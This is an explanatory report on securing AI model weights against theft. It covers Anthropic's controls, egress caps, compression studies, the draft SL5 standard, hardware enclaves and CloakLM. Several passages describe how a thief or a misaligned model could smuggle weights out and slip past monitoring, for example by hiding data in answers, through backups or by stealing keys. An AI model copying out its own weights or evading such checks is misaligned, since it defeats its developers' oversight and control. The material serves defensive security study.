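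| The weights, ready to send out | Egress limits | Makes the transfer slower and easier to notice |
| Any of these | Central monitoring | Raises an alarm at unusual patterns |

If an attack had to pass all ten controls, and each independently stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in 1,024 would succeed. Real controls are less independent. The same administrators may configure several of them, and one bad exemption can weaken more than one. An attacker can also choose a route where some of the controls don't apply. Adding controls therefore helps, but their number is a poor measure of their combined strength.

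Anthropic has withheld some of the exceptions. In the February edition, it removed part of a note on two-party control for reasons of public safety. ai.rud.is reports that by August Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions are reasonable, since publishing the caveats could help a thief find weaknesses. But the increase is hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have found more weaknesses or may have written a franker internal version with more to remove.

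An outside reviewer with the full text could tell the difference. Under the policy as revised in 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, may request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one for the August edition, according to thezvi.

Anthropic now also relies on these controls to stop its own models from copying out their weights while working inside the company. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the "blocking interventions" in its chapter on misaligned models, alongside sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably prevent such copying by future models.

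Some controls in the table would probably help little in such a case. A model doing legitimate work for Anthropic already runs on approved machines and networks, so it would pass several checks designed to catch outsiders. Two-party control, segmentation and the limits on moving data matter more because they restrict even trusted accounts.

### Why Anthropic expects defence to get harder

According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August edition, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop the sophisticated insiders and state attackers that ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, so its statement about them is an informed guess. Its admission about its own systems gives competitors and customers a reason to criticise the company, which makes the admission more believable.

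Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Each new site that holds a copy of the weights gives attackers another place to steal them, and the weights are only as secure as the least secure site. Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than defences, making determined attackers too sophisticated for a developer to stop reliably.

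Stealing model weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to get Claude's abilities without safeguards. It does this by checking customers more strictly, limiting zero data retention (agreements not to store a customer's conversations) and making it harder to train other models on Claude's answers. The effect is probably small for an individual whom Anthropic has refused an account, because that person could rarely steal the weights or pay for the hardware to run the model. It is larger for states and well-funded companies, so these measures may give some of the attackers that ASL-3 doesn't cover more reason to steal the weights.

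In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic cites Mythos's appeal to attackers and the number of AI agents working inside the company, which traditional access controls and monitoring were not built to handle. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, assigned some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

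### Evidence that the controls work

One result of the spring effort shows that an existing control can be far from fully applied. Anthropic says that fewer human and program accounts now have permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. In October 2024 the company was already planning to remove permanent, high-privilege access to weights, and in May 2025 it described two-party control as applying to any employee who needed such access. About a year later, enough accounts still had permanent access for the reduction to be worth announcing.

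These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Some of the accounts belong to programs, some may reach only customer data, and access to a system that contains weights doesn't always include permission to read them. Still, the statements fit Anthropic's 2025 admission that its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". A control can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers eleven months in which Anthropic had filters against biological weapons, but they were off for those chats.

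Outside checks are better evidence than a company's own description. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This is useful evidence that Anthropic follows its own procedures, but the audit uses general criteria and doesn't show whether a skilled thief could reach the weights. Outside auditors also examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic calls important, though a design review can't show how well Anthropic implemented the controls.

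The most informative test of these controls is to hire skilled attackers to try to get past them. The standard calls for independent testing by renowned experts, and Anthropic says that outside specialists simulate attacks on its systems. It doesn't say what they found, such as how far they got from a single stolen laptop or how long the security team took to notice them. Publishing results immediately could help a real attacker, but Anthropic could publish them after fixing the weaknesses.

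## Isolating the machines that hold the weights

Most of the controls on Anthropic's list are meant to keep a thief away from the weights. An egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave the machines, still works after a thief has reached the weights, because they are much larger than anything the model writes. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more.

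### The arithmetic of an egress limit

The minimum time needed to copy the weights over the capped connection is their size divided by the permitted rate. Even a skilled thief can't shorten that time without making the file smaller.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how quickly weights could be exfiltrated, or smuggled out. If a model takes up one terabyte and its servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, copying it out takes at least one day. So a cap on outgoing data set just above a busy service's normal traffic by itself gives little protection against a thief who can use the whole connection.

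A thief who wants to smuggle weights out through the model's answers would usually have to hide pieces of them in normal-looking text, because real users still expect real answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the developer log every request and answer, then re-run a random sample on a separate, trusted machine. The same model with the same settings should produce almost exactly the same words, so hidden data would show up as unexplained differences. Rounding differences between chips also change a word now and then, so a thief could still hide some data in changes that look like these.

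On Qwen3-30B, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), that room was less than 0.5% of what the answers could carry. The check wrongly flagged less than 1% of legitimate output. In the one-terabyte example, the minimum copying time rises from one day to more than 200 days.

The calculation assumes that the thief has not tampered with the logs or the checking machine and has no other way to get the weights out. The last assumption is hard to meet. A cap on the servers that answer customers does not protect a copy on a research machine. Nor does it protect an encrypted backup stored somewhere less secure, because a thief who has taken the backup needs only the key from the guarded servers, and a 32-byte key fits under any cap. Developers therefore have to guard backups and key systems as closely as the servers.

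### How much a model has to write

How low a developer can set the cap depends on how much text the model has to send out. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay the AI safety group Redwood Research first posted in February 2024, compares the size of the weights with that of all the text a model writes over its working life. A developer that expected its best model to write vastly more text than it had read in training would usually do better to spend more on training. On this reasoning, lifetime output is probably at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and compression might close the gap.

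The essay gives the example of a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of the world's eight billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. A thief couldn't get the whole model out even by replacing every book with stolen data.

But 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. In a small experiment published with the essay, compression got below one bit per token but looked unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model, leaving no safety margin.

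The argument also works better for a developer's best model than for its cheap ones. Developers keep cheap models small so that they can serve huge numbers of users, and the total output of such a model may be many times the size of its weights. A reader's comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives an example of how usage affects the risk. If 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model leak in every user session, the whole model takes more than 40 years to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion. According to a reply in the same discussion, a core assumption of the method is that total output and weights are of comparable size.

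The essay, whose author is not a security expert, estimates a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about 60% that they would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. In either case, an intruder could still run the model where it is and take only its answers.

### Compression helps both sides

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

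The evidence is better for the lower end of that range than for the upper end. The researchers shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a factor of about 14. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At a factor of nearly 28, it fell to 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at a factor of about 11, although the researchers used less computing to restore that model, which may explain part of the loss. The figure of 100 relies on Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger again. The researchers measured how closely its compressed parameters matched the originals but did not test what the compressed model could still do.

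The kind of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues base their estimates on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, and assume that a thief can use only a small share of the traffic. If each user receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), their formula gives a copying time of about 16 years. If each user receives one image a day instead, the time falls to about four months. With the 32-fold compression they assume, the times are about six months for text and four days for images.

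The developer can deal with images fairly simply by generating them, along with sound and video, on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

A strict cap delays a theft, but the delay gives little protection if the developer rarely checks its alarms. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, a thief who needs 200 days would go unnoticed about 82% of the time. If the daily chance were 2%, the thief would succeed less than 2% of the time.

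The study also assesses three defences that change the weights themselves:

| Defence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weights to resist compression | Made compression 3–10% harder | Too small to change the copying time much |
| Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together | The researchers could undo it cheaply for one layer of a model | Recovering a whole model was much harder, so it may still slow a thief |
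| Hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use | Took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training | Nobody tried to remove the mark on purpose |

Brown and colleagues favour the hidden mark because it is cheap and fairly robust. It can help a developer find the leak and take a thief to court, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The developer also needs the stolen copy to read the mark, and is unlikely to get it from an intelligence agency that uses the model in secret.

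Defenders can use compression too, because smaller answers let a developer lower the cap without cutting off users. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this mainly with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They compressed chat answers to about a tenth of their size without changing a word. When the model first rewrote its answers more briefly, solutions to competition maths problems shrank to between 3% and 4% of their original size.

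In their most striking result, a small model, Haiku, gets help from a large one, Opus, in the form of ten yes-or-no answers. These amount to ten bits, less than 0.4% of the size of a typical full answer. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku then solved 23–72% on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones.

Opus's help mattered less than these numbers suggest. Haiku recovered nearly as much when it answered its own ten questions. Help from Opus added at most about nine percentage points on any of the eight benchmarks, and Haiku did better alone on two of them. Opus also had the correct solution to refer to, which it wouldn't have in normal use. The ten-bit exchange is therefore an interesting idea for the most dangerous models, but the ordinary compression results are the ones a developer could base plans on.

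The effects described in the two studies roughly cancel out. A thief might make the weights about 14 times smaller, but a developer might make the answers 10 to 30 times smaller and tighten the cap to match. The developer's job is easier because it can compress its answers openly, while the thief has to do heavy computing on someone else's servers without being noticed.

### The draft standard for SL5

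A developer can set a far lower cap if the protected machines don't serve the public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, aiming for SL5, the top of RAND's scale. It is version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted online in May.

The six authors lead or work for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. By the time of the draft, the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the text.

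The draft builds on an existing government catalogue of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53, which many high-security organisations already follow. Some of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft is an overlay, meaning that it repeats the original wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI.

For example, one control in the catalogue requires organisations to prevent data from being smuggled out, but doesn't prescribe a device. The overlay adds that a developer should do this with hardware that physically limits the outgoing data rate. A second control in the catalogue covers two-party control, and the overlay adds that one of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance whenever the action involves weights.

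Version 0.1 draws on ICD 705 for its building requirements. ICD 705 is the US intelligence agencies' set of rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive secrets. Later versions are meant to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for classified data in the cloud. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, so a developer that followed all of it would still be well short of SL5.

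### Inside and outside a weight enclave

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a private network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can join several sites through encrypted links, each protected by two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which are smaller, separately isolated groups of machines that hold the protected models. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not network them directly to one another.

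Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps outgoing data, and anything too large for the cap must leave on encrypted disks under physical guard. The cap is there in case every other defence fails. It would also slow a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out, although this set of measures does not yet include any specifically for that threat.

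Work that needs direct access to the weights has to happen inside, and most other work can stay on the outer network:

| Work | Place | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning a protected model | Enclave | Tested and signed software only |
| Running the model to get answers | Enclave | Answers leave under the cap |
| Studying the model's internal workings | Enclave | No interactive coding |
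| Trying out new code | Outer network | Testing and signing before the code enters an enclave |
| Running experiments that the model has designed | Outer network | Confined machines with few privileges |
| Running less dangerous models | Outer network | No direct access to protected weights |
| Serving the public over the internet | Neither | No outside connections |

For example, a protected model helping with AI research might generate an idea for an experiment and develop it inside the enclave, perhaps over hundreds of pages. Only a short plan crosses the boundary. On the outer network, a less capable model turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine. The results can go back into the enclave without using any of the outgoing allowance.

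Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap, but want developers to set it according to the size of the model and the threat. A rough calculation suggests that the cap would rarely restrict text output. If copying a one-terabyte model is to take at least a year, the enclave can send out at most about 32 kilobytes per second, or some 460 million words of text a day. Dividing this by 14 to allow for compressed weights leaves about 33 million words a day, enough for a thousand researchers to receive about 33,000 words each.

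The same allowance would be far too small for a public service. A hundred million users reading ten pages a day would need 500 billion words daily, about a thousand times what even the looser cap permits. Unlike RAND's version of SL5, the draft makes no exception for copies that serve customers, so a developer couldn't sell online access to a model it kept on this network.

Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that point, more of a model's economic value comes from the research it does inside the company. That may be right, but a company that still depends on selling access to its best model would give up much of its income.

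### What isolation costs

Training across several sites is probably the hardest thing to reconcile with enclaves. In ordinary distributed training, the sites keep sending one another proposed changes to the weights, and a full set of changes can be about as large as the weights themselves. Under the cap in the example above, a single exchange could take a year. Moving disks by van is much faster, but the number of trips is limited. Thiergart and colleagues mention an arrangement they call speculative, in which sites train separately and exchange their changes by disk once a day. They concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

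They might still relax this rule. It is based on doubt about whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they have asked outside experts for evidence. Disks are also risky, because each one holds all or a large part of a model and somebody has to carry it out of the building. The cap protects only the network, so encryption and guards have to protect the disks.

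Research would also slow down. A researcher studying why a model makes a certain mistake would normally type a command, look at the result and try something else, perhaps fifty times in an afternoon. In an enclave, each new piece of code has to be tested and signed before it can run. A developer could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of analysis tools in advance, but tools that can do more are also more useful to a thief.

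The building rules affect even people who never touch the weights. Every access point to the outer network has to be in a specially built zone with hardly any windows and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Staff enter through a double set of locking doors. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may be there without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Taken literally, this would require an ordinary researcher to have either the clearance meant for those who look after the weights or an escort all day. The rule may be an oversight in a first draft, but if it is intended, it would be one of the most expensive in the document.

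Screening incoming data causes another delay. Text or code from outside could contain material designed to corrupt a model or sabotage its research, so it has to wait in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and people review anything the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A cap on outgoing data does not stop harmful material from coming in.

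Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an intruder controls the rest of the server or attacks the chip physically, and the commercial chips it discusses do not fully meet this requirement. Developers have to press chipmakers for such features while a chip is still being designed, years before they can buy it.

A private company can check a job applicant's record and interview referees, but it lacks a government's powers to investigate people. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal from the American think tank IFP, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Such a programme would spread the cost and suit problems that no single developer can solve, such as chip design. It would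 also give the government a much larger role in how private companies run their laboratories.

### What exists so far

Egress limits are in use, though Anthropic described its own as "preliminary" in May 2025. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low. It gave no figure for the rate.

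Anthropic reported that setting any limit, whatever the rate, required its staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect. The company also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this.

The checks on answers are at an earlier stage. Rinberg and colleagues have published working code and tested it on four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, so the company knows the method, but the paper doesn't report that any frontier developer uses it.

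No one has yet built a weight enclave as the draft defines it. The Task Force wants developers to prepare the buildings, chips and staff they would need to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to, rather than switch now. It hopes to make such a switch possible by 2028 or 2029.

That may be too late for the models the draft is meant to protect. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be building its successors without human help within one to two years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5, unless the industry changes course. A developer in that position would have to choose between delaying the model and running it on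 machines that a determined state could break into.

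## Encryption while the model runs

A model that serves the public has to run on networked machines, where the weights and users' prompts are normally readable in memory. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that this exposes prompts to the provider and, if the provider rents its machines, to the cloud company that owns them.

Confidential computing limits this exposure with a trusted execution environment, or hardware enclave, which is a protected part of a single machine. The processor blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from accessing the enclave's memory. The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard are much larger, since each is a whole group of isolated machines.

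### One protected request

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), sets out a reference design for a chatbot service that protects both the model's weights and users' questions, such as a request to explain a medical report.

When the server starts, before the user types anything, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software the server loads. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint with its own secret key, and the signed fingerprint is called the attestation.

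The server then needs the weights, which are kept encrypted in ordinary storage. The enclave creates a new public and private key pair and sends the public key to the key management system as part of its attestation. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If they match, it uses the enclave's public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so an administrator who records the whole exchange still can't decrypt the weights.

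When the user's phone connects, it sends a random number that the server has to include in a fresh attestation, so an impostor can't reuse an old one. The phone checks the number, the fingerprint and the chipmaker's signature, and then encrypts the question so that only this enclave can read it. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, therefore handles only data it can't read. In an ordinary service, the encryption may end at the load balancer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* warns that such a machine could record thousands of readable requests while engineers are looking for a fault.

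The enclave decrypts the question and passes it over an encrypted link to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's computing. The GPU works on unencrypted data, but other programs can't access its memory. The enclave then encrypts the answer, returns it to the phone and discards the conversation.

| Step | Keeps out | Still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Anyone who has altered the server's software | The chipmaker, which certifies the signing keys |
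| Releasing the key to the weights | Staff and intruders running unapproved software | Whoever decides which software to approve |
| Encrypting the question | Network operators and the company's other servers | The app on the phone, which makes the checks |
| Computing the answer | Administrators, the hypervisor and other cloud customers | The enclave's own software and hardware |
| Returning the answer | Network operators and the company's other servers | The phone that decrypts it |

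### The trust that remains

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A chatbot that secretly copied every conversation would still have a valid fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone with something at stake to be able to read the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, which let different people compile the same code and get identical files. Without reproducible builds, the company that compiles the program could secretly add something that isn't in the published code.

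Control of the key to the weights matters just as much. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option for a developer, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights elsewhere, even if the enclave worked correctly. RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for a key that the enclave creates and never releases. This is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. For a very risky model, the developer could also keep the key system disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

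According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), users of one Google Cloud service can have Intel check a machine's attestation before the machine receives any keys. They no longer have to rely on Google for this check, although Intel also makes some of the processors.

WhatsApp users check Meta's enclaves with an app that Meta also makes, so Meta could secretly remove the checks in an update. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing if everyone received the update, but less chance if only one person did.

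Apple, Google and Meta make it hard to single out one user's requests on the server side. An outside company relays each request and removes the user's internet address, at least while the system is choosing a server. The phone sends a credential that proves its right to use the service without identifying its owner. An attacker who has broken into one server therefore can't easily direct a particular politician's questions to it.

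### How the four designs differ

| Design | Hides prompts from the operator | Hides weights | Main hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Yes | Not a stated aim | Apple chips; also Nvidia and Intel chips at Google | Introduced in 2024, extended in June 2026 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Yes, from individual insiders | Not a stated aim | Google's own AI chips, AMD processors | First release in November 2025 |
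| Meta's Private Processing | Yes | Not a stated aim | Nvidia H100 GPUs, AMD processors | In WhatsApp; design paper updated in October 2026 |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' confidential inference | Optional | Yes | Various | Research published in June 2025 |

Apple gives outsiders the most to check. It promises to publish every version of the server software within 90 days of listing that version's fingerprint in a public log, and its devices will not send data to a server running unlisted software. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the servers remotely, even in an emergency.

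*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026. The machines there use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple wants the attestation to rest on security hardware from at least two independent companies wherever a compromised component could leak user data, so that a flaw in one company's chip isn't enough to expose that data. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users had only some of them.

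Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system with less outside control. Google's AI chips don't have a standard enclave, so the company hardens the machines around them and calls the result "comparable to a typical TEE". The phone trusts a built-in public key, and Google's internal systems control which servers may use the matching private key. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but postponed outside inspection of the attestations to a later release.

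Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that users are well protected against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. They thought this was unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. Apple reduces this problem by using several chip suppliers at Google's data centres, although Apple's own chips present the same problem.

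Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system originally intended for tasks such as summarising unread messages. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for whole conversations with Meta's AI. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log of approved software.

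Some information still leaves Meta's enclave in readable form. If a prompt requires recent news, the model sends a search query to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, and doesn't attach the user's identity. But a query that short can still name a rare disease and a small town, which could be enough to identify the user. Users can see the queries and turn off web search.

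Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design is the only one of the four intended to hide the weights too. It would let a developer rent a cloud company's machines without giving that company the model. If training also ran inside an enclave, the design could keep the weights from the developer's own staff.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a version that is less ambitious for now, in which a small "loader" decrypts data and passes it to the AI chip. The rest of the server's software, which changes often, stays outside the trusted part. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. Not every AI chip fully supports confidential computing, so Anthropic still relies on cloud companies to secure their buildings and hypervisors. This version would therefore protect the weights better from an intruder in Anthropic's other software than from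 the cloud company.

Anthropic called this early research and didn't commit to a product. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such private services by mid-2027. It also argues that a single enclave can protect both prompts and weights, so a developer that builds one for its customers' privacy could also improve its weight security.

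### Flaws in the software and the hardware

Before Meta's system launched, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in it, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made the enclave leak messages while its attestation still looked valid. Meta now checks those settings strictly.

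In another case, the attestation didn't include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who had broken into an enclave once could have posed as a genuine server indefinitely. Meta added the number. It fully fixed 16 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect private AI services but that many small details have to be right. The findings are a good argument for outside audits and a reason for caution about any design that hasn't had one.

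Software can't fix every hardware weakness. Researchers have published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's enclaves. According to Trail of Bits, AMD doesn't claim that its design fully protects against advanced physical attacks, so protection also depends on the data centre's physical security. Nor does AMD claim to protect against some attacks that infer secrets indirectly, for example from how a program uses shared memory. AMD issues security updates for its firmware, the chip's built-in software, and Meta's app rejects servers whose firmware is too old.

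The main memory of Nvidia's H100 GPU isn't encrypted. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the memory's high speed make the memory difficult to read from outside. The high-speed link between H100s isn't encrypted either, and Meta is considering newer hardware, such as Blackwell, that can encrypt it.

Enclaves are therefore better at stopping remote intruders and curious administrators than at stopping people who can open the machine. This is a problem for a developer that rents its servers, because the enclave is supposed to exclude the cloud company's technicians, who can open the machine.

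Operators try to limit what an attacker gains from one compromised machine. Apple takes detailed images of the components in its own servers before sealing them, and keeps a ledger of the Google machines it uses. Meta publishes a list of its authorised machines, which makes it harder to pass off a compromised one as genuine. These measures protect user data better than weights, because user data is spread over many servers, while every server that runs the model has to decrypt the weights and a thief needs only one complete copy.

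Confidential computing nevertheless ranked fourth in importance when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which would address the physical attacks that current enclaves handle badly, ranked eighth.

### What enclaves cost in speed

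Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. Once the data arrives, the GPU computes at about its normal speed because its memory isn't encrypted. A large model with a long prompt therefore slows down relatively little, since it does a lot of computing for each byte transferred.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports less than 1% extra delay, measured in a research prototype running Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the delay at 10–20%, citing a 2024 study of the H100 and a 2025 comparison of enclaves on ordinary processors and GPUs. Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" on Google's new Blackwell machines but give no figure.

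A service with 10,000 GPUs would need about 100 more if each request kept its GPU busy for 1% longer, and 2,000 more if the increase were 20%.

The lower figure may be too optimistic for a frontier model. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, so developers have to spread them over many GPUs. Data then moves constantly between chips and sometimes between racks. Jain and colleagues note that enclaves don't encrypt traffic on the ordinary network between racks, so a developer would have to protect that traffic separately or fit the model into one rack.

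Some drawbacks don't appear in speed tests. A chatbot normally saves its intermediate calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each turn. To protect privacy, Meta discards them after every request, and the phone resends the conversation history each time. Engineers also lose their usual tools for finding faults, because they can't log in to a running server and they see only log entries that Meta has approved in advance.

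### CloakLM and chips without enclaves

Many AI chips in use today have no enclave or have one that is turned off. CloakLM is a program that makes weights harder to steal from such chips. Serving software normally places a model's weights in long, orderly blocks of GPU memory, and someone who obtains a raw copy of that memory can use the order to reassemble the model. CloakLM scatters pieces of the weights at random and can reshuffle them later. It also fills spare capacity on the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

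Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They found no measurable delay in normal use, although loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Copying 48 gigabytes out of a GPU took more than eight minutes with CloakLM, up from 45 seconds. Without CloakLM, the researchers could rebuild 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time.

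A second test simulated a thief listening to the link between processor and GPU to copy a small program that sorts items into two classes. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

These results cover two known attacks, and a thief who studied CloakLM might do better. Jain and colleagues claim only that it makes theft harder. CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, whereas an enclave is designed for cases where they aren't. CloakLM doesn't hide prompts from the operator either. It is most useful against someone who reaches the GPU's memory from outside the server's software. Because that memory is readable even on an H100 with its enclave turned on, a developer could sensibly use both CloakLM and an enclave.

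### Computing on data that stays encrypted

The surest way to hide a prompt from the operator would be to keep it encrypted on the server. Fully homomorphic encryption makes this possible in principle. If E(x) is the encrypted form of a number x, the server can calculate E(x + y) and E(x × y) from E(x) and E(y) without access to x or y. Running a language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a server could produce an encrypted answer without decrypting the prompt. Users would not have to trust the chipmaker or the operator to keep the prompt private.

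The obstacle is speed, because an encrypted number is much larger than the original and each calculation on it takes far more work. Anderson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the best methods were still "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI. The techniques can handle small jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Even a 10,000-fold slowdown would turn a five-second answer into a wait of about 14 hours.

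Splitting the calculation among several independent companies so that none sees the whole prompt is also impractical for now. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a particular model produced an answer. But it also slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Hardware enclaves are therefore the practical choice for large models, despite their weaknesses.

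### Misuse that the operator can't see

An operator that can't read prompts won't see when a user asks for help with a biological weapon. Developers normally filter requests, investigate suspicious users and close accounts, and enclaves affect each of these safeguards differently.

Filtering can continue because a classifier can run inside an enclave. Google's system checks each answer inside the enclave before returning it to the phone. Meta's system may also classify what users send, but Meta designed it so that the company can't learn the result, even from the amount of traffic between machines.

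Anthropic has suggested a stricter rule that would let the loader run the model only if a safety classifier had signed the request. This could be more reliable than an ordinary filter, because nobody could remove the rule without changing the loader's fingerprint. It might have prevented the eleven-month gap when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for some contractors' chats, if those chats had gone through the same loader.

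Encryption hinders investigation much more. If a service received 100 million harmless prompts a day and its classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would turn away 100,000 of them a day, and staff couldn't open any to find out why. They also couldn't search past conversations for dangerous requests the classifier had missed. They would have to improve the classifier using test prompts, complaints and conversations that users had chosen to share.

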